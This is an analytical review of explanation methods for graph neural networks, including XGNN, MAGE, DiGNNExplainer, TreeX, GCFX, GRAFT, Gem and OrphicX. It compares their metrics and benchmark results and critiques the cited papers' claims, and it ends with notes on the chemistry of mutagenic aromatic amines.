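Every molecule MAGE generated was valid on all six molecular datasets in the comparison, largely because its last step discards invalid combinations. The average class probability on Mutagenicity was 0.996, compared with 0.941 for XGNN and 0.924 for GNNInterpreter. A simpler variant, which kept any motif that scored above 0.9 when the target GNN classified it alone, reached 0.989. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using motifs, and little from the learned weights.

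XGNN took 54 seconds per graph on Mutagenicity. MAGE took 539 seconds to train and then 0.003 seconds per graph, so it takes less time in total after about ten graphs. MAGE only works for molecules, and it can't show that a model responds to an absurd pattern, since its building blocks all come from real compounds.

### Graphs with several node types and real features

XGNN gives each node only a type. This is enough for a molecule described by its elements, but not for a bibliography such as DBLP, which links authors, papers, conferences and terms, and describes each author by keywords. Das and Heindorf (2026) introduced DiGNNExplainer for such graphs in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*.

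To train a diffusion model on graphs, a program randomly replaces more and more of a real graph's edges and node types, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn a random graph into a new one that resembles the data. DiGNNExplainer trains a separate diffusion model for each graph size, usually from 10 to 15 nodes. If the data is one large graph, it first cuts out 200 small pieces of each size. Other diffusion models generate the node features.

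The target GNN isn't used in any of this training. DiGNNExplainer generates 1,536 candidate graphs, discards those with impossible links (such as a link between two node types that are never linked in the data), and runs the target GNN on the rest. The explanation for a class is the candidate to which the GNN assigns the highest probability of that class. The search can therefore find only patterns that the diffusion models produce, but optimizing the score can't lead it to strange graphs.

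In predicting an author's research area in DBLP, the average class probability was 0.999 for DiGNNExplainer and 0.243 for XGNN, which is about what an even split between the four areas would give. The comparison is unequal because Das and Heindorf had XGNN, which can't generate keywords, explain a different GNN that received only node types, which reveal little about an author's research area. When DiGNNExplainer explained this restricted GNN, its average fell to 0.641, against 0.561 for GNNInterpreter. This is still the best result, but the lead over GNNInterpreter is much smaller than the 0.999 figure suggests.

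### How to score a generated graph

Nobody knows in advance what a trained model's typical member of a class should look like, so researchers rely on indirect measures.

The most common measure is the probability that the model gives the target class, and it is also the easiest to misread. Wang and Shen ran their MUTAG classifier on random graphs, and it gave the non-mutagenic class an average probability of 0.932. XGNN's 0.991 for that class is therefore weak evidence that the method works. Its 0.986 for the mutagenic class is stronger evidence, because random graphs averaged only 0.068. *MAGE* uses this measure to compare its method with Gem, whose subgraphs averaged 0.874 and 0.889 for the two classes of Mutagenicity. But Gem tries to preserve the model's prediction for one molecule, even when the model is unsure, so a lower average doesn't make its explanations worse.

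When researchers build the data themselves, they can check whether an explanation contains the motifs they planted. Das and Heindorf compute the share of a class's known motifs that the generated graph contains. On BA-Shapes, this share was 0.766 for DiGNNExplainer and 0.292 for XGNN. For real data, they use groups of closely linked nodes in place of known motifs. Neither version of the measure depends on the target GNN, so a correct explanation of a model that has learned a shortcut, like Wang and Shen's House-X classifier, would score poorly.

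A third measure asks how far the generated graphs are from real ones. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of graphs by a property such as the number of neighbours per node. In its common squared form it is

MMD = (average similarity between two real graphs) + (average similarity between two generated graphs) − 2 × (average similarity between a real and a generated graph)

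Similarity is 1 for graphs with identical values of the property and approaches 0 as the values move further apart. If the real and generated graphs have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If all real graphs share one value, all generated graphs share another, and the similarity between the two groups is 0.5, the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Das and Heindorf's tests of XGNN on MUTAG show why probability alone is not enough. The target GNN gave XGNN's graphs an average probability of 0.952, but their MMD for the clustering coefficient was 0.853. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked, so it is above 0 only if the node belongs to a triangle. Triangles are rare or absent in MUTAG's compounds, whose rings typically have five or six atoms. The large distance suggests that XGNN often built triangles, which a limit on bonds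 per atom permits, and that the target GNN still gave them high probabilities. *D4Explainer*, another diffusion method, had the opposite problem on the same data. Its clustering MMD was only 0.033, but its average probability was 0.433, below the 0.5 of an even split between the two classes.

How realistic the generated graphs appear also depends on which property is compared. DiGNNExplainer's MMD on MUTAG was 0 for clustering, a local property, and Das and Heindorf conclude that it generates the most realistic graphs. But they also compared the graphs' spectra, sets of numbers that summarise the overall pattern of connections. By this measure, DiGNNExplainer's graphs were further from the real ones than those of XGNN, GNNInterpreter and D4Explainer on all seven datasets. On MUTAG its spectral MMD was 1.042, against 0.080 for XGNN.

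*GIN-Graph* (2025), a generator designed to improve on GNNInterpreter, has its own rules and score for selecting valid explanation graphs. Papers use many different measures, so the table covers the few comparisons that reran XGNN and reported the same one, the probability of the target class averaged over both classes.

| Comparison | Data | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
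| Wang and Shen | MUTAG | 0.989 | 1.000 | – |
| *MAGE* | Mutagenicity | 0.941 | 0.924 | 0.996 |
| Das and Heindorf | MUTAG | 0.952 | 0.780 | 1.000 |

Wang and Shen also reran XGNN on Is_Acyclic, where it failed. *MAGE* runs it on the AIDS dataset and three small sets of compounds tested for causing cancer in rodents. XGNN ran out of memory on a sixth dataset, which has 40,353 molecules. Das and Heindorf extended XGNN to node classification and ran it on DBLP, the film dataset IMDB and four synthetic datasets.

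GNNInterpreter's average on MUTAG was 1.000 in its developers' test and 0.780 in a competitor's. The two tests used different target GNNs and settings, so both figures could be correct, but differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little when the same method's results can vary this much. On the synthetic datasets, Das and Heindorf's target GNNs were so biased towards one class that even DiGNNExplainer's graphs averaged only 0.315 on BA-Shapes, which has four classes.

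Run times are comparable only within one paper, since hardware and settings differ. On MUTAG, Das and Heindorf measured 5 seconds for GNNInterpreter, 27 for XGNN, 658 for D4Explainer and 6,910 for DiGNNExplainer. Nearly all of DiGNNExplainer's time went into training the diffusion models. Its run time hardly depends on the size of the data, because it always trains on small pieces of it. On DBLP, which has 26,128 nodes, DiGNNExplainer took 5,875 seconds and D4Explainer took 39,175.

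### Rules that can express alternatives

Better generators don't help when a class has several causes, such as two toxic chemical groups, A and B. A single graph can't show that either group is enough, or that a third group, C, must be absent. The logical rule "(A or B) and not C" can express both conditions.

*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeX, a method that finds such rules and tests whether they can replace part of the model. It first groups nodes that have similar features inside the target GNN. The neighbourhoods of the nodes in each group form a small subgraph. TreeX then groups similar subgraphs across the training set into concepts and picks a typical subgraph to illustrate each one.

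Next, TreeX learns rules about which concepts are present or absent. Ordinary logic has no gradients, so during training TreeX uses numbers between 0 and 1. Within a rule, it computes "or" as the larger value and "and" as the product. For example, if a molecule has the values 0 for concept A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, then "A or B" is 0.9, "not C" is 0.9, and the rule "(A or B) and not C" is 0.81. If C rises to 0.9, the rule's value falls to 0.09. A class can have several rules, any of which may apply.

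The last step connects the rules to the model. TreeX replaces the target GNN's pooling of node features with a weighted sum over the rules that apply:

ô = φ(Σᵣ wᵣ zᵣ eᵣ)

φ is the target GNN's own classifier, unchanged. zᵣ is how strongly rule r applies to the graph, eᵣ is an embedding computed from the rule's concepts, and wᵣ is the rule's weight. TreeX adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between ô and the scores that the original GNN gives to all classes. The user gets a list of weighted rules and, for any new graph, the rules that apply and the places where their concepts occur.

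Lu and colleagues compared TreeX with three earlier rule-based methods by how often each method's rules predict the same class as the GNN. On BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset whose classes depend on combinations of motifs, TreeX agreed with the GNN on 89.0% of graphs and the next best method, LogicXGNN, on 82.7%. On Mutagenicity, LogicXGNN was slightly better, with 81.4% against 80.4%. They report that TreeX was about 20 times faster on Mutagenicity, taking 30 seconds instead of 610, but they took the other methods' times from the LogicXGNN paper rather than measuring them, so part of the difference could be due to hardware. They did not run XGNN, which produces no predictions to compare.

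Lu and colleagues' own dataset, BA-Neg, has four classes, some of which depend on the absence of a motif. When they removed "not" from the rules, the overlap between the reconstructed and original class probabilities fell from 92.3% to 71.6%. Removing "or" from inside the rules had less effect on BA-Neg, where the overlap fell only to 91.6%, and on Mutagenicity the overlap rose from 79.3% to 82.1%. This may be because TreeX can still express alternatives by giving a class several rules.

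Agreement of 80% on Mutagenicity also means that the rules get one in five of the GNN's predictions wrong. Removing a rule shows how the reconstruction changes, which is evidence about the GNN only where the two agree. A more direct check would remove the pattern and rerun the classifier itself. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* runs this kind of test on GNNs that learn typical subgraphs for each class during training. It masks the subgraphs with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions change. Two earlier models, ProtGNN and PGIB, did poorly on this test. The paper's own model, GraphOracle, did better, but it is a new classifier, so it can't explain an already trained one.

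### Counterfactuals for a whole class

A typical graph for one class doesn't show what separates that class from others. Mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules both contain carbon rings, for example, so a reader who sees a ring in a generated graph can't tell whether it matters. A counterfactual is a graph that is very similar to a given input but gets a different prediction, so the difference between the two points to something the model is sensitive to.

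Most counterfactual methods explain one input at a time. *GCFX* (2026) summarises counterfactuals for all the graphs that a model assigns to a class. Its first stage trains a generator with two encoders, one for the graph's actual class and one for the class it should change to. Both encoders translate each node's surroundings into entries from a shared list of 1,024 local patterns, and a decoder turns these entries back into a graph. Training rewards the generator for changing the prediction and for keeping changes to the input small. Because the generator also learns to reproduce the real graphs, its counterfactuals should stay close to the data.

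The second stage chooses a small set of counterfactuals that is close to as many inputs as possible. Its main measure is coverage, the share of the class's graphs that lie within a fixed distance of at least one chosen counterfactual. Distance is the estimated number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other, scaled to allow comparison. The algorithm repeatedly adds the counterfactual that increases coverage most. Suppose three candidates cover the molecules {1, 2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6}. The algorithm picks the first and then the third, because the third adds two molecules and the second would add only one.

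The closest rival is GCFExplainer, which searches for counterfactuals by random edits. With up to 50 counterfactuals for each real dataset, the results were:

| Data | Coverage, GCFX | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Average distance, GCFX | Average distance, GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 59.83% | 53.27% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AIDS | 31.94% | 27.28% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BBBP (entry of compounds into the brain) | 29.87% | 28.79% | 0.18 | 0.16 |

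GCFX covers more molecules but needs larger changes on all three datasets. Its coverage lead on BBBP is only about one percentage point. More importantly, the summaries leave out about 40% of the molecules in Mutagenicity and roughly 70% in the other two datasets, so they describe only part of the model's behaviour. The user also has to read fifty graphs and compare each with the inputs it covers, whereas XGNN produces only a handful of graphs.

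The third measure, validity, is meant to show how decisively the prediction changes. As printed, its formula divides the probability of the original class by the highest probability of any other class, which would give higher scores to counterfactuals that fail, so the intended ratio is presumably the reverse. The measure is also capped at 1.5, which a two-class model reaches with a probability of just 0.6, so GCFX's score of 1.31 on Mutagenicity is weak evidence of how confident the changed predictions were. *GCFX* shows examples of rivals' impossible molecules, such as a fluorine atom with four bonds, but doesn't count how often either method produces them. It doesn't rerun XGNN, whose graphs aren't tied to particular inputs and so have no natural coverage.

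### Which node features matter to a class

In many node-classification tasks, the important information is in the node features, not the links. For example, a citation network may describe each paper by the words it contains, and a user may want to know which words lead the model to assign a paper to a topic. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) ranks the node features that matter most to each class.

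GRAFT first selects ten nodes of the class. It begins with the one closest to the average embedding and repeatedly adds the node furthest from those already chosen, so that the ten cover the variety within the class. For each node it then computes integrated gradients:

IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(αx) / ∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients multiplies the feature's value by the average gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the actual one. This avoids the saturation that affects the plain gradient. For example, suppose a function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 3 its gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. The integrated gradient is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the function's value at x = 3.

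GRAFT averages the absolute values over the ten nodes and ranks the features. A large language model can then turn the top 15 into a sentence about the class.

To test whether GRAFT could expose a shortcut, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature that was present in 95% of one class and 5% of the others, and trained new GNNs on the altered data. The feature ranked in the top three for its class in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and first in nine. They acknowledge that counting which features are common in the class would also have found it. The test shows that GRAFT can find a strong shortcut, but not that it explains the model any better than such a count. A sharper test would train the GNN while the added feature was random, then explain it on data where the feature matched the class. A method that reflects the model should not rank the feature highly there, even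 though a count would.

On some datasets the feature also ranked highly for classes it did not belong to. One likely reason is that GRAFT takes absolute values, which makes strong evidence against a class look the same as strong evidence for it.

Other comparisons with simple counting gave mixed results. Sahoo and Mishra measured the GNN's accuracy when it received only the top 20 features per class. On PubMed, a set of medical papers, accuracy was 0.806 with GRAFT's features and 0.683 with the most common ones. On Coauthor-CS, a network of computer scientists, it was 0.903 with GRAFT's features and 0.924 with the most common ones. Sahoo and Mishra did not run XGNN, which generates graph structure and can't rank hundreds of words.

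They also retrained each GNN with five random seeds and compared the lists of top features. On Coauthor-CS, two lists of 20 features shared only about five or six on average. This need not be a fault in GRAFT, since the retrained GNNs may rely on different words. A stable list can also be a poor one. For one architecture on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in five classes, all five seeds gave identical lists, but a GNN given only those features had an accuracy of 0.200, the same as guessing.

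## How Gem learns to produce explanations

Like PGExplainer, Gem trains one network to explain individual predictions. But Gem's network learns from finished explanations, which Gem first produces by deleting edges from each training graph and recording how much worse the target GNN's prediction becomes. Lin and colleagues call this step distillation and base it on a definition of causality from economics.

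### From Granger causality to a score for each edge

The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that x causes y if we can predict y better with all the available information than with the same information minus x. Suppose a company forecasts its sales from past sales, prices and advertising. If the forecasts get worse without the advertising data, advertising "Granger-causes" sales. The definition concerns only predictive value, so x can Granger-cause y without actually causing it. For example, a falling barometer improves forecasts of rain but doesn't make it rain.

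In Gem, an edge takes the place of x and the target GNN makes the forecast. The contribution of an edge e in a computation graph G is

Δ(e) = L(y, f(G without e)) − L(y, f(G))

where f is the target GNN, y is the true label and L is the loss function from the GNN's training. For a classifier, L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If deleting an edge lowers this probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.69 and the edge's contribution is 0.47. If deleting it raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution is −0.12.

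Because Gem calculates the loss from the true label, it can misjudge which edges matter when the GNN is wrong. Suppose the GNN gives a harmless molecule a probability of 0.9 of being mutagenic, and deleting one bond lowers this to 0.4. That bond explains the mistake. But deleting it reduces the loss from 2.30 to 0.51, so its contribution is −1.79 and Gem treats it as the least important bond. The target models of Lin and colleagues were 88.5% accurate on Mutagenicity and 78.6% accurate on NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds screened for activity against cancer cells. If accuracy was similar on the training graphs, about one in five NCI1 masks shows evidence for an answer the GNN didn't give. Replacing y with the predicted class would solve this problem and remove Gem's need for labels.

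### Distilling a mask from one graph

Picking the edges with the highest contributions would ignore how edges work together, so the distillation algorithm has further steps:

1. Delete each edge on its own from the full graph and compute its contribution. Then drop the edges with the lowest contributions and score the rest again.
2. Sort the edges from the lowest contribution to the highest.
3. Go through the list in this order, deleting each edge from what is left of the graph. If the loss rises, put the edge back and record the rise as its weight. Otherwise, leave it out.
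4. Delete the remaining edges with the lowest weights until K edges are left. The user chooses K.

Under an optional rule, the algorithm keeps only the largest piece whenever a deletion splits the graph, so the explanation stays connected. Lin and colleagues use this rule for molecules, because the explanation should be a functional group (a small set of bonded atoms that gives a molecule its typical behaviour). They advise against it for graphs of cells in tissue samples, where the relevant cells may lie apart.

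The published pseudocode appears to have two errors. It computes each edge's weight as the old loss minus the new one. This is negative for every edge it keeps, so step 4 would delete the most important edges first. It also deletes another edge when exactly K are left, leaving K − 1.

Distillation runs the target GNN about twice per edge, or roughly 60 times for a typical molecule in Mutagenicity. This step took Lin and colleagues 90 seconds for 1,000 molecules.

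### The autoencoder that imitates the masks

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Gem uses a graph autoencoder but trains it to output the distilled mask instead of the original graph. The encoder has three GCN layers and gives each node i a list of 16 numbers, zᵢ. The decoder then computes a weight for each pair of nodes:

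weight of edge ij = σ(zᵢ · zⱼ)

The dot product zᵢ · zⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ maps the sum to a weight between 0 and 1. For example, (1, 2) and (1, 0.5) have a dot product of 2 and a weight of 0.88, while (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have a dot product of −1 and a weight of 0.27. Gem ignores pairs of nodes that have no edge in the input. Training reduces the squared difference between these weights and the distilled ones.

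When Gem explains a node's class, the autoencoder's input must identify that target node. Gem therefore labels every node with its distance from the target and uses these labels as node features. The target gets 0, its neighbours get 1, nodes two edges away get 2, and so on.

A graph classifier has no target node, so Gem labels nodes with the Weisfeiler–Lehman algorithm. The algorithm gives all nodes the same label at first, then repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours. After one round on the path 1–2–3, the two end nodes share a label and the middle node has a different one. For link prediction, Lin and colleagues suggest labelling each node with its distances from both ends of the link, but they didn't test this.

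### Why Gem doesn't need the target GNN's weights

Distillation only compares the target GNN's outputs for different versions of a graph, so it needs only query access to the model. The autoencoder then learns from the finished masks. Its training adjusts only its own weights, so no gradient has to pass through the target GNN.

Once trained, Gem takes a graph and returns edge weights without querying the target GNN or receiving its predicted class. If retraining the GNN changes its prediction for a molecule, Gem's explanation stays the same until someone repeats the distillation and trains Gem again. *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related explainer whose generator also receives the predicted class as input.

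### When two copies of a motif are present

Suppose a graph contains two five-node houses, A and B, with six edges each. The target GNN gives the true class a probability of 0.95 if at least one house is complete, and 0.05 otherwise. Deleting any single edge leaves at least one house complete, so the loss stays at 0.05 and every edge has a contribution of 0.

All the edges are now tied, so their order in the sorted list is arbitrary. Suppose the first house edge in the list belongs to A. Deleting it doesn't raise the loss, so the algorithm leaves it out. House A is now broken, and only B supports the prediction. Deleting any edge of B would raise the loss from 0.05 to 3.00, so the algorithm puts each of B's edges back and gives it a weight of 2.94. A's other edges no longer affect the loss, so the algorithm removes them too. Distillation therefore keeps house B, but it would have kept house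 A if an edge of B had come first.

The autoencoder can't learn this choice. If the two houses occupy matching positions in the graph, the encoder gives their matching nodes identical codes, so the decoder gives both houses the same weights. If the distilled weights, scaled to a maximum of 1, are 1 for B and 0 for A, the decoder minimizes squared error by giving every edge in the two houses a weight of 0.5. With K = 6, Gem must pick six of these twelve tied edges and may return half of each house. The target GNN would no longer predict the class from such a subgraph.

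Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) distinguish sufficient from necessary explanations in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for evaluating explainers. An explanation is sufficient if it leads to the same prediction on its own, and necessary if removing it from the graph changes the prediction. They point out that one prediction can have several sufficient explanations. House B is sufficient but not necessary, because house A would still lead to the same prediction if B were removed.

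Real data may often contain such alternatives. When Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity with different random seeds in *GNNX-BENCH*, two ten-edge explanations of the same prediction typically shared only about six edges. The explanations preserved predictions about equally well, so Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist. Some of the variation could also come from unimportant edges included only to bring the total to ten.

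### In what sense the explanation is causal

Gem's edge score is in one respect stronger evidence than Granger's original test, because Gem deletes the edge and runs the model again. An edge therefore doesn't score highly just because it tends to occur alongside the real cause. Granger's test uses only observational data, so a barometer can pass it even though barometers don't cause the weather. Gem's experiment is on the model, so its result is not direct evidence about chemistry. Deleting a bond can also produce a graph unlike any the GNN has seen, and part of the effect may come from that unfamiliarity.

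In the example with two houses, however, the result doesn't follow from Granger's definition of causality. No edge causes the prediction under that definition, because the GNN predicts just as well without it. B's weights come from the later deletions and measure what B contributes once A is gone. B is enough for the prediction, but it would be wrong to say that B caused it and A didn't. Shapley values, which average the contributions over all possible orders of deletion, would treat the houses equally and give each of the twelve edges 0.25, but they require many more runs of the model.

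For a new graph, the trained explainer uses what it learned from the training masks to predict what an experiment would show, without running one. Users who can query the target GNN can check the prediction by running the GNN on the subgraph.

Lin and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They write that edges depend on each other and that applying Granger causality directly could detect false causes. They argue that distillation is a workable approximation, and that graph rules such as connectivity make it more reliable. They also state that they treat the selection of each edge as independent of the others. The connectivity rule prevents scattered explanations, but it can't help with the two houses, since each house is connected.

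They also argue that Gem, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer share one additive form:

score of a subgraph = ψ₀ + the sum of ψᵢⱼ over the edges it contains

ψ₀ is a constant and ψᵢⱼ is the weight that the method gives to edge ij. According to Lin and colleagues, all three approximate the same goal, a small subgraph with high mutual information with the prediction.

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Gem each return one weight per edge, but the argument doesn't show that the sum of these weights approximates the GNN's output. In the two-house case, no set of weights could do this. An additive formula that gives 1 for either house alone and 0 for no house must give 2 for both, while the GNN's output for both is no higher than for one. Unlike Gem, which first deletes edges one at a time, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer adjust all the edges of a mask together, so their search can respond to combinations of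 edges that single deletions miss.

### OrphicX, the follow-up

A year later, the same three researchers and Hao Wang criticised Gem's independence assumption in *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022). They argue that the assumption can make explanations worse, because edges depend on each other and GNNs are nonlinear. They also suspect that distillation destroys recognisable patterns, since Gem did poorly when they compared its edge weights with known motifs.

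OrphicX doesn't delete edges. It also trains a graph autoencoder, but divides each node's 16-number code into three "causal" numbers and thirteen "spurious" ones. All sixteen together have to reconstruct the input graph, while the causal three alone produce the explanation mask. Training pursues four aims at once:

- a strong causal effect of the three numbers on the prediction
- a good reconstruction of the graph
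- a small explanation
- similar outputs of the target GNN for the explanation and the full graph

To estimate the causal effect, OrphicX has to deal with a confounder, which is something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Node features are a confounder here because they affect both the codes and the GNN's prediction. OrphicX uses a standard correction called backdoor adjustment:

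P(y | do(Z_c)) = Σ_X P(y | Z_c, X) · P(X)

Z_c stands for the causal numbers, X for the node features and y for the predicted class. "do" means setting Z_c to a value instead of observing it. Suppose half of all graphs have features of type 1 and half of type 2. For a certain value of Z_c, the GNN predicts the class with probability 0.8 for type 1 and 0.4 for type 2. If 90% of the graphs with this value are of type 1, the plain average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. The adjusted value uses the proportions among all graphs, so it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.

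OrphicX needs no true labels, but unlike Gem, it needs gradients from the target GNN. OrphicX's causal claim also depends on an assumed diagram of what influences what.

The causal term may contribute little to the results. Qiu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *PAGE: Parametric Generative Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2024, unrelated to the *PAGE* of Shin and colleagues) by removing the term and measuring how often the target GNN made the same prediction on the explanation as on the original graph. On Mutagenicity, the average over five explanation sizes was 70.9% without the term and 71.5% with it. The OrphicX paper reports that the term concentrates the causal influence in the chosen three numbers. The term seems to organise the code as intended without improving the explanations much, perhaps because the fourth aim already rewards preserving the prediction.

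### What Lin and colleagues measured

The main measure in the Gem paper is explanation accuracy:

explanation accuracy = (number of explanations on which the GNN repeats its original prediction) / (number of predictions explained)

This measure tests only whether the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction, so either house in the example would pass. Despite its name, it doesn't compare the explanation with a known correct answer. It also ignores confidence, so an explanation still counts as a success if the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.99 for the full graph to 0.55 for the subgraph. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which fall from 4.60 to 0.20 here. On log-odds too, Gem's subgraphs generally stayed closer to the original output than those of the other methods.

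The table gives part of their results for explanation accuracy, in per cent. K is the number of edges in the explanation.

| Data | K | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 5 | 93.4 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| BA-Shapes | 6 | 97.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Tree-Cycles | 6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 94.4 |
| Tree-Cycles | 8 | 92.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 10 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 89.4 |
| Mutagenicity | 15 | 66.3 | 67.1 | – |
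| Mutagenicity | 30 | 83.4 | 80.9 | – |
| NCI1 | 15 | 56.9 | 59.3 | – |
| NCI1 | 25 | 68.9 | 69.6 | – |
| NCI1 | 30 | 72.8 | 72.0 | – |

On BA-Shapes with K = 5, Gem scores 93.4, which is 13% higher than GNNExplainer's 82.4 and 30% higher than PGExplainer's 71.9. The Gem paper reports an improvement of up to 30% and says it was over GNNExplainer, but the figure fits the comparison with PGExplainer. That lead falls to 7% with K = 6. A house motif has six edges, so five can't cover all of it.

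The BA-Shapes test was also small. All of GNNExplainer's scores on it are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the test used 34 nodes. If so, each node counts for 2.9 percentage points, and Gem's lead over GNNExplainer at K = 5 is about four nodes.

Gem's advantage is less consistent on the other datasets. PGExplainer did better on Tree-Cycles with K = 6, and GNNExplainer did better with K = 10. GNNExplainer also did better at K = 15 on both sets of molecules and at K = 25 on NCI1. The scores for molecules are less impressive than they look because there are only two classes. About 55% of the molecules in Mutagenicity are mutagenic, so if a GNN classified every subgraph as mutagenic, any explainer would score about 55%.

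Gem's clearest advantage is speed. On BA-Shapes, an explanation took 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for PGExplainer and 265.2 for GNNExplainer. These times exclude preparation. For Mutagenicity, distilling about 1,000 molecules and training on them took about 96 seconds, while GNNExplainer needs about a quarter of a second per molecule, so Gem saves time only after about 380 explanations. Qiu and colleagues measured 24 seconds of training for Gem on Mutagenicity and more than 150 seconds of distillation, which is still about half the total time PGExplainer and OrphicX needed.

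### The gap between distilled and learned masks

Lin and colleagues also report that on Mutagenicity with K = 15, the distilled masks themselves reached 90.7%, while the trained explainer reached 66.3%. Most molecules therefore have a 15-bond subgraph that preserves the prediction, and deleting edges finds it. Most of the shortfall from 100% occurs when the autoencoder predicts the masks from the graph alone.

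The comparison somewhat favors distillation, which selects edges by nearly the same standard that the test applies. It runs the target GNN on each molecule and keeps the edges that support the true label, which is usually also the GNN's prediction. The autoencoder receives neither the GNN's outputs nor the label.

With more edges (K = 30), the gap narrows to about 12 points on Mutagenicity (95.8% against 83.4%) but stays at about 24 points on NCI1 (97.1% against 72.8%). One cause may be arbitrary choices between equivalent patterns, which the autoencoder can't reproduce. Another may be that the decoder has to express every edge's importance as a product of two node codes.

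The trained autoencoder is hard to justify for a user with only a few predictions to explain. Distillation takes about 0.09 seconds per molecule, which is faster than GNNExplainer, and it preserves far more predictions than the autoencoder does. Lin and colleagues say that distillation can serve as the explainer when the true labels are known. It would also work without true labels if the predicted class were used instead. The autoencoder is useful when someone needs thousands of explanations quickly, or when each query to the target GNN takes a lot of compute.

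### Tests by other researchers

Several later papers used Gem as a baseline. In one of them, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) call explanation accuracy the "probability of sufficiency". The table shows the scores for K = 6 as percentages.

| Test | BA-Shapes, Gem | BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer | Tree-Cycles, Gem | Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer |
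|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gem paper | 97.1 | 88.2 | 86.1 | 14.3 |
| *OrphicX* | 94.1 | 67.6 | 74.3 | 20.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | 52.3 | 45.6 | 29.9 | 59.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 97.1 | 88.2 | 71.4 | 17.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 76.4 | 82.4 | 74.2 | 64.3 |

Gem's absolute scores vary between papers. With K = 5 on BA-Shapes, Li and colleagues obtained 94.1% using the official code, close to the original 93.4%, but the OrphicX paper, by Gem's developers, reports 64.7%. On Tree-Cycles, Gem scored below its original result in all four later tests. *GANExplainer* (2023) reports a 35% improvement over Gem on this dataset with K = 7, so Gem can't have scored more than 74%, compared with 87.5% in the original paper.

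This may be partly because Tan and colleagues explained a smaller GCN than Lin and colleagues did, and a subgraph that is enough for one model may not be enough for another. GNNExplainer's scores vary just as much, but the ranking varies less. Gem beats GNNExplainer in four of the five tests on each dataset.

On real data, this lead disappears. Li and colleagues kept between 50% and 90% of each molecule's edges. Over five sizes, Gem averaged 67.0% on Mutagenicity and 68.8% on NCI1, while GNNExplainer averaged 66.4% and 69.2%. Tan and colleagues found Gem well behind on NCI1 (52.2% against 62.2%) and on CiteSeer, a citation network (72.7% against 90.1%). Qiu and colleagues report the same Mutagenicity scores for Gem as the OrphicX paper at all five sizes, so they probably didn't run a separate test.

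Li and colleagues also removed the explanation from the graph and ran the target GNN on the rest. On BA-Shapes with K = 5, removing Gem's edges lowered the GNN's accuracy by 56 percentage points, compared with 71 for GNNExplainer and 79 for OrphicX. Gem's drop was the smallest among the four methods they compared, so its subgraphs were the most sufficient but the least necessary. We would expect this if the rest of the graph often contains other support for the prediction, as in the two-house example, but the test doesn't show that this was the reason.

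Most of these researchers were proposing a rival to Gem, but Kosan and colleagues proposed no new explainer. Their benchmark compared Gem with six other methods for finding sufficient subgraphs. No method performed best on every dataset, but they recommend GNNExplainer or RCExplainer, a method that looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction. They attribute GNNExplainer's good results to its separate optimisation for each graph, the slow step that Gem's trained network was meant to replace.

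## What the three methods say about mutagenic molecules

Predicting whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria is the only task with published examples of all three methods. The examples show what each method gives a user, although the models being explained are different.

### The chemistry in brief

Papers on explaining these models mostly look for nitro (NO2) and amino (NH2) groups on an aromatic ring (a flat, stable ring, usually of six carbon atoms).

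An aromatic amine becomes dangerous only after enzymes add oxygen to its nitrogen and a further reaction leads to a nitrenium ion. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* identifies this ion as the substance that ultimately causes the mutations. The rest of the molecule can prevent this. Anilines (benzene rings with an amino group) are not mutagenic in the Ames test, the standard bacterial test, if they also carry a group that pulls electrons away strongly or moderately. In the database behind *Predicting Aromatic Amine Mutagenicity with Confidence*, 630 of 936 primary aromatic amines (67%) were mutagenic.

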